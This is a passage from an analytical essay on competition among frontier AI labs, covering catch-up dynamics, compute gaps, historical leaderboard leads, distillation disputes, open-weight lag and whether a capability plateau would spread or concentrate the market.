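After ten years, someone who hands out one-hour jobs and checks the results would see little reason to pay extra for the leader's model, but someone with a year-long project could use only that model. Fogelson and colleagues call these stylised estimates, not forecasts, and the 14,000-hour figure should not be taken literally. Still, the same two models produce both results, so a claim that rivals are catching up means little until we know which measure it uses.

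The table also shows that convergence can be slow. In the one-hour column, the gap peaks at 34 percentage points about three and a half years after the start.

### What the evidence favours

Gundlach and colleagues cite scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, as evidence of convergence. The gap between the best model overall and the best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens closed quickly. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a leading lab can also sell a small model in that price range, so the comparison doesn't show that a different company caught up. When they used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the results were inconclusive, with a gap that looked constant or growing.

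A benchmark's maximum score can also make a follower look as if it has caught up when it hasn't. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a curve to the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. On that curve, ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. When a leader scores 70%, a follower with a tenth of the compute therefore scores 51% and makes 1.6 times as many mistakes. When the leader scores 99%, the follower scores about 98% but makes more than twice as many mistakes.

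The gap between two labs on broader measures depends mostly on the ratio of their compute. On the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points whatever the starting level, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would stay about 0.39 points behind. That is more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But the frontier was rising by 0.55 points a year, so the follower would be only about eight and a half months late.

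Evidence from games supports the same conclusion. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) shows that Elo ratings in board games rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, whether the ratings are for the best agents or averages over six training runs. A fixed ratio of compute therefore gives a fixed gap in Elo. At the slope measured in Connect Four and Pentago, a program with a tenth of its opponent's compute would lose about four games in five, however strong both became. The gap stopped mattering against human opponents long ago, since any cheap smartphone can beat the world chess champion.

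Average loss can also hide large differences in ability. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on arithmetic. One model always gets it right, and another gives the right answer a probability of 10%. Their average losses differ by only 0.0023 (a thousandth of ln 10), but only the first can do arithmetic reliably. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some abilities appear only once loss falls below a particular level. OpenAI's models may be an example. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), they became transformative in mathematics and cybersecurity at losses below 0.8, and at about 0.76 they produced a run of pioneering results on open mathematical problems. That difference of 0.04 would have looked trivial in advance. Reinforcement learning (RL) was improving over the same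 months, so lower loss may not explain all of the gains.

On balance, the follower catches up on any fixed job and stays behind on open-ended work for as long as the leader keeps growing.

### What changes when the leader hits a ceiling

If the leader stops improving, it matters much less whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio, because a follower that keeps improving narrows both.

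Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the clearest account of why. When training gets more efficient, more developers can afford any given capability, which they call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. At the same time, every developer can reach a higher capability with the budget it already has, which they call the performance effect. (They took both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applies them to data instead of compute.)

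Cheaper training lets more labs match existing capabilities, but a leader with a large budget uses the savings to develop new ones and so stays ahead. If capabilities hit a ceiling, the leader can no longer do this, while cheaper training still helps followers catch up.

Even without a technical ceiling, a product can reach a point where a better model no longer helps its customers. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a voice-controlled device that recognises a fixed list of commands. Its customers gain nothing from a model that is better at recognising rare words. Followers can therefore catch up in one use after another while the best models continue to improve.

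How long a follower takes to catch up depends on which sources of growth it still has. The table shows how long it would take to match a leader that has ten times its effective compute and has stopped improving. Every row except the first uses growth rates from Gundlach and colleagues.

| What the follower still has | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to match the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Growing budget, cheaper chips, better methods (recent frontier trend) | 15× | 10 months |
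| Flat budget, cheaper chips, better methods | 3.9× | 20 months |
| Flat budget, cheaper chips, methods at half speed | 2.3× | 2.7 years |
| Flat budget, cheaper chips only | 1.4× | almost 7 years |

All of this assumes that the leader gains nothing from the cheaper chips and better methods that help the follower, which is true if the leader has hit a ceiling but not if it has only run out of money. If investors froze both firms' budgets, both would keep improving at the same rate, and the follower's excess loss would stay at 1.41 times the leader's. A funding collapse, the most likely cause of a general halt, is therefore one of the less helpful kinds of halt for a follower that can't raise money either.

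A shortage of text would fall somewhere in between. Both firms would be limited to the same public text, so the follower could match the leader once it could afford an equally large model, unless the leader also had private text.

### How know-how spreads

Cheaper compute is the most dependable way for rivals to catch up, since it needs no cooperation from the leader. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match that performance for a tenth of the price. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute large developers needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years. Running costs also fall quickly. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate of a ninefold drop per year, the slowest they found.

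Rivals could once rely just as much on published methods. Mertens and colleagues estimate that progress shared by the whole field multiplied effective compute 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. But the leading labs now publish much less. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

When labs keep their methods secret, knowledge spreads mainly through people. Pilz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, apart from leaks and independent rediscovery, new methods were spreading mostly through employees who changed companies. A researcher can't take a thousand-page training log to a new job but can remember which ideas failed, which spares a lab that is behind many experiments. Spies may instead try to steal a model's parameters, because that would give them its whole capability at once.

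Open weights give the same thing away legally. A developer that publishes a strong model lets every weaker firm start from it, so the weakest firms catch up fastest. The practice has also become a political issue. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) writes that the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. But weights alone don't reveal the training data or methods, so a firm that builds on an open model still has to learn how to make the next one.

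### Distillation

A follower can also train its model on answers from the leader's model, a technique called distillation. Labs commonly distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a rival's model without permission leads to disputes.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. The same month the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory that names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". According to the advisory, the companies got access partly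 through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations".

The volumes are small compared with pretraining data. If an average exchange ran to 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. Their value would have to come from their content. The agencies say the companies sought out the models' written reasoning, the sort of material a follower would otherwise have to produce with its own RL runs.

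It is much less clear how much capability this transferred. The agencies say it significantly shortened development and cut its cost, but a count of exchanges can't show how good the follower's model would have been without them. The accusers also have an interest in tighter protection for American labs.

A lab that relies on distillation can get close to the leader's model, but then it has nothing more to copy. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what would happen to the gap if American labs slowed down on purpose. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the US, which includes distillation, smuggled chips and purchased RL environments. Only the homegrown part could let a follower overtake a leader that had stopped. Today's gap doesn't show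 how large that part is, so a follower might catch up quickly and then stall too.

### What could keep the leaders ahead

The convergence model covers only the prediction of a fixed body of text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure that it extends to RL. This is a serious gap, because Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster just as labs turned to RL. The model's reasoning may still partly apply, since RL scores also level off, and a follower with the same tasks should approach the same score as the leader. The leader's advantage would then be harder tasks, which start-ups sell to more than one customer.

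Secret methods are harder to assess. Mertens and colleagues found that companies differ widely in how efficiently they turn compute into scores, by up to 61-fold compared with small developers. But these differences mattered most for small models. At the frontier, compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance at the start of the period they studied and 88% at the end. If that still holds, leaders stay ahead mainly because they buy more chips, and a halt in spending would stop their lead from growing.

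There are good reasons to doubt that it still holds. Their data end in March 2025, and they calculate compute from model size and training text, which leaves out RL. Kaplan's account of 2026, in which better methods produced most of the gains, is evidence against it. They also count the use of a stronger teacher model as part of a company's "secret sauce", so some of what looks like private skill may come from distillation.

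Fogelson and colleagues accept that leaders may keep their best methods to themselves, but argue that on measures with a maximum, the follower still reaches it unless shared progress stops completely. That is correct, but a follower that gets only half of the progress in methods needs about 32 months instead of 20 to match a leader that has stopped improving, and much longer to approach one that is still improving.

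Private data may be the most durable secret. Patel and Han found that better text helped more than better model design in their small experiments, though they used only public text, so the results are at best suggestive about private data. A departing employee can describe a model design from memory but can't memorise a text collection. Experience with customers is also hard to copy, because a company with millions of users sees where its model fails on real work, which a follower without users has to guess. Distillation partly overcomes these barriers, because a model's answers reflect what it learned from data the follower never sees.

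The most worrying possibility for followers is that a leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research. Pilz and colleagues raised this in a footnote in 2023, and METR has since estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's agents, working on their own, completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March, although OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls the agents' performance uneven. In the two-firm example, if the leader's pace of progress doubled and the follower's did not, the ratio of their excess losses would grow by about 50% a year.

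Followers can also rent the leaders' released models for research, so a leader's advantage in automated research is limited to its unreleased models and having enough chips to run them in large numbers. This advantage lasts only while research keeps finding improvements. At a true ceiling, a thousand automated researchers would find no more than ten would, and followers would have time to catch up.

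## Who has held the frontier since 2022, and how large were the leads?

Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since GPT-3.5 came out in March 2022. OpenAI held it for most of that time, usually by a small margin. It opened a large lead twice, with GPT-4 in 2023 and with the first reasoning models in late 2024, and lost each lead within a year.

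### The changes of leader

GPT-3.5 scores 118.6 in Epoch AI's data, four points above PaLM, a 2022 model that Google kept private. The table starts with GPT-4 and lists each time a different firm took the record. Most of the scores come from Epoch AI's list of frontier models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported the last two when those models were new.

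| Record taken | Firm and model | ECI | Lead over best rival firm | Firm kept the record for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | 126.2 | 11 | 11.5 months |
| February 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 | 6 weeks |
| April 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 1.1 | 10 weeks |
| June 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 | 12 weeks |
| September 2024 | OpenAI, o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 | 6.5 months |
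| March 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 | 16 days |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 7 months |
| November 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 2.8 | 23 days |
| December 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 2.0 | 6 months |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.8 | about 3 months |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 2 | about 2 months |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 5 | – |

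From the release of GPT-4 to June 2026, OpenAI held the record on 1,020 of 1,183 days, or 86% of the time. Google held it twice, for a total of 39 days.

Many of these leads are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Claude 3 Opus led GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but Epoch AI's 90% range for each model is at least six points wide. The scores also change as Epoch AI adds new results. By late October, GPT-6 Astra's score had risen from 166 to 169, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Epoch AI also began publishing odds, and Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72% chance of being the more capable model.

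The same lead in points also represents less time than it used to. According to Epoch AI, the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year, while the record has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. A 5-point lead represents ten months of progress at the old pace and about four months at the new one. Other firms have also been matching the leader sooner, taking 11.5 months to match GPT-4, four months for o1-mini and seven weeks for GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026.

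OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month Fable 5.2 came out. They are the top two models on ECI, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

### Other measures put other firms first

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, put Claude Fable 5 about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on its Intelligence Index in June 2026. On Epoch AI's ECI, Anthropic's lead that month was less than a point. Part of the difference comes from the choice of rival, because Epoch AI also scores GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version that scores 3 points higher than GPT-5.5.

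The two indices also differed on Google. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index on 28 October, when only selected users had access to it, but OpenAI still held Epoch AI's record when Fable 5.2 arrived twelve days later. By late November, the top three models on the Artificial Analysis index were Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, in that order.

Human judges see much smaller gaps. On the Arena leaderboard, people compare two answers and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI reports March 2026 ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google, 1,481 for OpenAI, 1,449 for Alibaba and 1,424 for DeepSeek. If these ratings work like chess ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61%. On ECI that month, OpenAI was first and xAI was more than 6 points behind.

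The leader also depends on the type of work. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. They found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite being weak at software engineering, and they called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive.

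Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a near-consensus among insiders that Anthropic had pulled ahead "in the areas that mattered" by late 2025 and early 2026, above all in coding agents. But Anthropic didn't take the ECI record until June.

### How many firms were close behind

INET's *Neural Network Effects*, which summarises a working paper by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, counted 14 companies in October 2024 whose models beat the original GPT-4 on popular benchmarks. On Epoch AI's list, only six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba) had a model that scored above GPT-4 by the end of that month, and xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek joined them in December. Some of the difference is probably because Epoch AI leaves out models with fewer than four benchmark results.

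A count like this can only go up, because GPT-4 is a fixed reference point. It is more useful to count the firms that were close to the leader at the time, so the table counts those within 10 ECI points, including the leader. At 5 points per doubling of task length, a firm 10 points behind has models that can handle tasks about a quarter as long as the leader's can.

| End of | Leader | Best rival firm | Lead | Firms within 10 points |
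|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Anthropic | 5.1 | 6 |
| August 2024 | Anthropic | OpenAI | 1.0 | 8 |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Google | 7.5 | 4 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | xAI | 0.6 | 7 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | Google | 2.0 | 6 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | 0.8 | 8 |

OpenAI's o1 cut the group by half in four months, but seven months later the group was nearly back to its old size. In July 2026 the group's eight firms were Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Google, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI and Alibaba. Only OpenAI was within 5 points of Anthropic, and Moonshot was just outside that range.

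Google rejoined the leaders in the autumn. In July its best model was still Gemini 3.1 Pro from February, 8 points behind the record. Gemini 4 Argon, released publicly in October, scored 166 when the record was 169, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. There are no equally complete figures for the other firms since then, but the record has risen by almost 12 points since July, so a firm that released nothing new would have dropped out of the leading group.

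Several firms have fallen back after getting close:

- Meta was 1 point behind the record in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, and almost 12 points behind in April 2025 with Llama 4. It returned a year later with Muse Spark, 6 points behind.
- Mistral, the French company, was 2.5 points behind in July 2024 and 19 behind in April 2026.
- xAI came within 0.6 points in July 2025 with Grok 4. Its Grok 4.5 was more than 8 points behind a year later.

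Others seem to have stopped competing. The Chinese company 01.AI was 9 points behind GPT-4 in late 2023, but Epoch AI lists no models from it after early 2024 and none from Baichuan after 2023. Absence from the list doesn't prove that a company gave up, because Epoch AI concentrates on models that could plausibly be near the frontier. Still, tmychow writes in *The Intelligence Consolidation* that dozens of frontier labs rose and fell within three years. New labs keep arriving, such as the start-up Thinking Machines, which entered the list in July 2026, 12 points behind.

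### DeepSeek's entry

DeepSeek improved quickly. Its V2 model scored 124.6 in May 2024, a little below GPT-4. V3 reached 133.1 on 26 December, and the reasoning model R1, which anyone could download, reached 139.7 on 20 January 2025.

The Next Web (2026) describes that month as proof that a Chinese lab could match Silicon Valley's best. On ECI, R1 fell slightly short, scoring 3 points below o1, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier. DeepSeek was second to OpenAI, ahead of Google and Anthropic, until Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, roughly an eighth of what Claude 3.7 Sonnet took.

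DeepSeek has not been that close since. It was 5 points behind the record in May 2025 and more than 12 behind when it released V4-Pro in April 2026. A July update to its smaller V4 model narrowed the gap to 8. By then Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the best Chinese model, about 5 points behind the record.

DeepSeek's entry is good evidence that a newcomer can reach second place within a year, but weaker evidence that it can stay there. R1 arrived when reasoning models were four months old and no lab had done much reinforcement learning (RL), so a follower had less to catch up on than it would have today.

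### How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by 3 months on average, or about 7 ECI points. Its May 2026 estimate, which covers the period since January 2026, is 4 months and 8 points. That increase is small for this kind of measurement.

In Epoch AI's list of scores, the best open-weight model in December 2023 was Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, which scored about the same as GPT-3.5, released 21 months earlier. By July 2024 Llama 3.1 405B had passed GPT-4o, which was ten weeks old. R1 scored between two OpenAI models that were one and four months old. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored between two that were about four and a half and five months old. These scores suggest that the lag of open-weight models shrank sharply in 2024 and has grown slowly since.

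Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier on some specific skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that in August the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity. In October Epoch AI put that lag at six to seven months, because the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored between two OpenAI models from March and April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

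Open-weight models look even weaker on real office work. Mantell and Stewart describe how Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, giving them about as much context as a new employee would get. The open-weight models struggled even on well-defined tasks. The closed models did better, but none of them reliably met Epoch AI's standard. Hong repeated the exercise with newer models and reached the same conclusion.

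Developers' own comparisons are more favorable to their models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. On ECI, however, it is almost 4 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed, lagged the frontier by an average of 7 months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The 14-month lag is probably the one between GPT-4 and DeepSeek's V2, which roughly matched it. Every model that set a record in those years was American. Kimi K3's lag of about 5 months is near the short end of the range.

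Computing power could account for a gap of this size. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, a sevenfold difference. By the estimate in the previous section, a tenfold shortage of compute delays a follower by about eight and a half months, so a sevenfold shortage would delay it by about seven. The match with Epoch AI's figure is partly luck, because individual labs train the models and the split of compute between them may be quite different from the split between countries.

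### Did rivals close in while OpenAI's pretraining stalled?

OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat from GPT-4 in March 2023 until the end of 2025, apart from GPT-4.5. If a pretraining stall were enough for rivals to catch up, they should have steadily closed the gap over those years and fallen behind again in 2026, when OpenAI's loss dropped.

The first 18 months fit the idea that followers catch up when a leading lab plateaus. OpenAI's scores barely rose between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the closest any leading lab has come to a plateau in the data. Its 11-point lead had gone by February 2024, and by that August eight firms were within 10 points of the record score.

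Anthropic, Google and Meta did not necessarily catch up because OpenAI slowed. They were spending far more on training than they had in 2022, and would have gained on GPT-4 anyway. If OpenAI had moved faster, it would have stayed ahead for longer, but nobody can say how much longer.

This pattern broke from September 2024 to December 2025, when OpenAI's loss stayed flat while its best score rose from 136.6 to 155.1. Its lead over the next firm had been vanishing, but it jumped to 7.5 points with o1 and was almost gone again seven months later, after rivals had built their own reasoning models. Loss stayed flat through all these changes in the lead, which followed RL much more closely than pretraining.

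The evidence from 2026 is worse for the idea. OpenAI's loss fell faster than it had in years, yet Anthropic, whose loss had been falling much more steadily, took the record from OpenAI in June and again in November. Better pretraining may have helped OpenAI pull away from Google, which went from 2 points behind the record in December to 8 behind in July, but Google has published no loss curve to check this against.

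nostalgebraist's explanation fits the record better. In this account OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, and the lead changed hands with each. Anthropic's best score went from 150 in November 2025 to 174 a year later, which is about 25 points a year, compared with 14 a year before that. It started the year 3 points behind the record and ended it 5 ahead. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed points the same way. Google gained about 14 points a year over almost the same period, so the whole field did not accelerate together.

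The table has eleven changes of leader, so it isn't very impressive that two of them coincide with two accelerations. Google took the record twice without any known change of pace, and OpenAI took it back from Anthropic in September 2026. But the leads that followed the two accelerations, 6.6 and 5 points, are the largest in the table after GPT-4's, which helps nostalgebraist's case.

Even so, there are only two cases, and in both RL was changing at the same time as everything else. The dates and scores fit both nostalgebraist's explanation of Anthropic's acceleration (RL) and METR's (AI help with research), so we can't tell from them whether a lab that falls behind needs a better method, more compute or better research tools.

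Public scores also leave out models that the labs keep private. *My picture of the present in AI* judges that Anthropic's best internal models speed up engineering more than OpenAI's do, and that OpenAI gets a substantially larger speed-up than Google DeepMind. It also says that Anthropic's best public models may even be better for this than OpenAI's internal ones. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The model scored 165 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, against 162 for GPT-5.5 from the same month. If Anthropic had released it to everyone, the change of leader that the table shows in June might have come in April.

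## Would a plateau spread the market or concentrate it?

Rivals can match a leader's model without taking its customers. By November 2024, more than a dozen labs had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, but Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) found that OpenAI still had a clear lead in users and revenue. At the end of 2023, its models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, including sales by its partner Microsoft, while Google had 7%.

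The order has changed since, but slowly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue between July and September 2026 at $16.8 billion, and The Next Web put OpenAI's at about $10 billion. Some of that gap comes from accounting, because Anthropic counts sales through its partners in full and, according to Axios, OpenAI does not. Anthropic had matched GPT-4 in early 2024, about two and a half years before that quarter, so a short plateau might leave market shares almost unchanged.

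### High fixed costs, low running costs

Korinek, an economist, and Vipra, who studies technology policy, describe a large fixed cost for pretraining a model, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each kind of work, and a low cost for each answer. Fixed costs don't grow with the number of customers, so the seller with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer.

Anthropic's accounts show how strong this effect is. In the first half of 2026, the company took in $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers and $9.7 billion on compute for research and development (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It spent 74 cents on compute per dollar of revenue. With twice as many customers and the same research spending, it would have spent 45 cents.

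Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could, as with water pipes. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argues in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that the costs of data and training, together with what a system learns from its users, can push some AI services towards a single supplier. If three labs each spend $20 billion a year building nearly the same model, together they spend $40 billion more than one lab would. But the duplication has some value, since a single lab might have been much slower to try reinforcement learning.

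Korinek and Vipra thought the tendency towards monopoly was getting stronger. The cost of frontier training was tripling every year, so a market of a given size could support fewer firms. They thought this realisation helped drive the takeovers of 2024, such as Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI, in which it hired the co-founders and most of the staff and agreed to pay $650 million for licensing. But the market was growing too, and they could not say whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

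If the frontier stood still, the cost of reaching it would fall instead of rise, as chips got cheaper and methods improved. At the 3.9-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues use for a lab with a flat budget, a training run that cost $1 billion at the start of a plateau would cost about $66 million two years later. Almost any large company could afford that, so the case for a natural monopoly in making models would be very weak.

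### Would the market tip?

Korinek and Vipra also worry about tipping, in which a crowded market collapses into one or a few dominant firms. After years of losses, the markets for search engines and social networks tipped because of economies of scale, network effects, data from users and customers' reluctance to switch.

A plateau would weaken most of the forces that concentrate the market. Network effects are already small for AI models, because a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. User data helps improve models, but Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans in which lagging firms can benefit more than leaders if the returns to extra data shrink fast enough. Those returns would shrink very fast on a plateau.

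Reluctance to switch would instead favor concentration. People try a new service when it is obviously better than their own. If no model is obviously better, most people will keep the service they have, which helps whichever firm has the most customers when progress stops.

Unlike the older platforms, AI labs can use their own models to speed up their research. This is the most direct route to a single dominant firm, but it only works while research keeps producing better models. So a plateau would probably rule out the most extreme kind of concentration.

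### Why the frontier stayed small while the market grew

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why some industries stay concentrated however large they become. The starting point is a textbook model in which customers spend a total of S a year, and each firm must pay a fixed cost F a year to compete. If n identical firms choose how much to sell, each earns S/n² before paying F. New firms enter until there is no profit left in it, so:

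number of firms = √(S ÷ F)

Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on frontier models and staying at the frontier costs $20 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's rate of spending on research compute in early 2026. The formula gives 3.2, so the market can support three firms. If the market grows to $800 billion and the fixed cost stays the same, it can support six.

Sutton argued that the fixed cost, F, often rises with the size of the market, S. In some industries a firm can spend more to make its product better, or seem better, and take customers from firms that don't. A bigger market makes this more rewarding, so everyone spends more. If F and S both quadruple, there is still room for only three firms. Sutton studied 20 food and drink industries in six countries and found that large markets could support many small firms in trades with little advertising, such as salt, but that markets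 for heavily advertised products stayed concentrated.

AI labs raise quality by spending on compute rather than advertising. The market has grown enormously since 2022, but only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index since GPT-3.5, roughly as Sutton's theory predicts.

On a plateau, extra compute would no longer produce a noticeably better model, so labs would have less reason to keep increasing their spending. If the fixed cost fell from $20 billion to $5 billion, a $200 billion market would have room for six firms.

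The formula assumes that all the firms can keep prices above their running costs. It puts the price at 1.5 times running cost with three firms and 1.2 times with six. If customers see the models as identical and buy the cheapest, even two firms may compete the price down to running cost, and then neither recovers its fixed cost. In Sutton's theory, tougher price competition reduces the number of firms an industry can support.

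A plateau would make the market cheaper to enter and less profitable. Labs might also start trying to outspend each other on something else, such as sales teams or software that connects a model to a customer's records.

### The case for spreading

In economics, the Bertrand paradox is the result that competition between just two sellers of an identical product can wipe out profit. Suppose two labs sell the same answer, and each pays 10 cents to produce it. If one charges 50 cents, the other can charge 49 and take every customer. The first then charges 48, and so on until both charge 10 cents.

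Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that AI comes unusually close to these conditions. At least three companies make frontier models of similar quality, and customers can see the similarity on hundreds of public benchmarks. The labs have similar costs and can change prices at any time. They can serve customers almost anywhere, so none has the local monopoly that protected many railways. Routing software lets customers switch models easily, and open-weight models are good enough for a growing share of uses.

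They expect prices to fall towards the cost of running the models once the "upgrade treadmill" slows, because the labs now set themselves apart mainly by training better models. Customers and the companies that build products on the models would then gain most.

The Bertrand result fitted the evidence well in 2024. Korinek and Vipra wrote that the leading labs' prices barely covered their running costs, and that OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92% in under 20 months. In the first half of 2026, however, Anthropic took in almost seven dollars for every dollar it spent on serving customers, far more than the Bertrand result would predict.

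Narayanan and Kapur attribute high margins of this kind to a temporary shortage of computing power, which they expect new data centres and better algorithms to relieve. That is plausible, because a lab without spare chips gains nothing by undercutting a rival whose customers it can't serve. But Anthropic's products also differ from its rivals', and customers valued its lead in coding highly in 2026. Nobody can tell how much of the margin comes from the shortage and how much from the difference in quality until one of the two disappears.

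If prices fell all the way to running costs, Anthropic's revenue for the same volume of work would drop by 85%. Cheaper AI would sell in larger volumes, but Narayanan and Kapur don't think that would be enough for investors to recover their money. They start from an estimate that AI infrastructure will cost $4 trillion to $8 trillion by the early 2030s. Earning that back in five years at a net margin of 5% would take revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of the world's GDP. A 5% margin is generous compared with the 2% to 4% typical of airlines. Five years is a reasonable time to recover the cost of chips, but a short one for buildings and power lines.

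If some labs failed, that would not necessarily relieve the pressure on the others. A model doesn't wear out, so whoever buys a bankrupt lab's model can keep selling access to it for little more than the cost of electricity and chips. Similarly, telecoms companies built far too much fibre-optic capacity in the late 1990s, prices crashed, and roughly $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared. The cables stayed in the ground, and the internet companies that used them profited instead.

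### The case for concentration

A market can have many similar models and still have only a few firms that make money. Which firms those are depends on who owns the things that stay scarce.

Hardware is the obvious candidate for concentration. By one estimate, Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips when Korinek and Vipra were writing. Narayanan and Kapur looked at six capital-intensive industries and found that two, chip manufacturing and cloud computing, had partly escaped the usual squeeze on profits. TSMC has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chip production, and cloud customers sign long commitments and pay fees to move their data out.

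Narayanan and Kapur expect the labs to copy the cloud companies by making it hard for customers to leave. A lab is harder to replace when its software holds a customer's documents, workflows and years of conversation history than when it sells only answers. An AI agent that works with every team in a company also picks up knowledge that nobody has written down. Unless the customer can take that knowledge elsewhere, they say, it is stuck with the agent.

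Larger companies are better placed than the independent labs to bundle AI with software that businesses already pay for. Microsoft can include its AI assistant in its office software, and Google can do the same in Workspace. The assistant then appears to cost the buyer nothing extra, while an independent lab has to persuade the same buyer to open a new budget line. The lab may succeed if its model is much better than the bundled one, but on a plateau its model would not have that large a lead.

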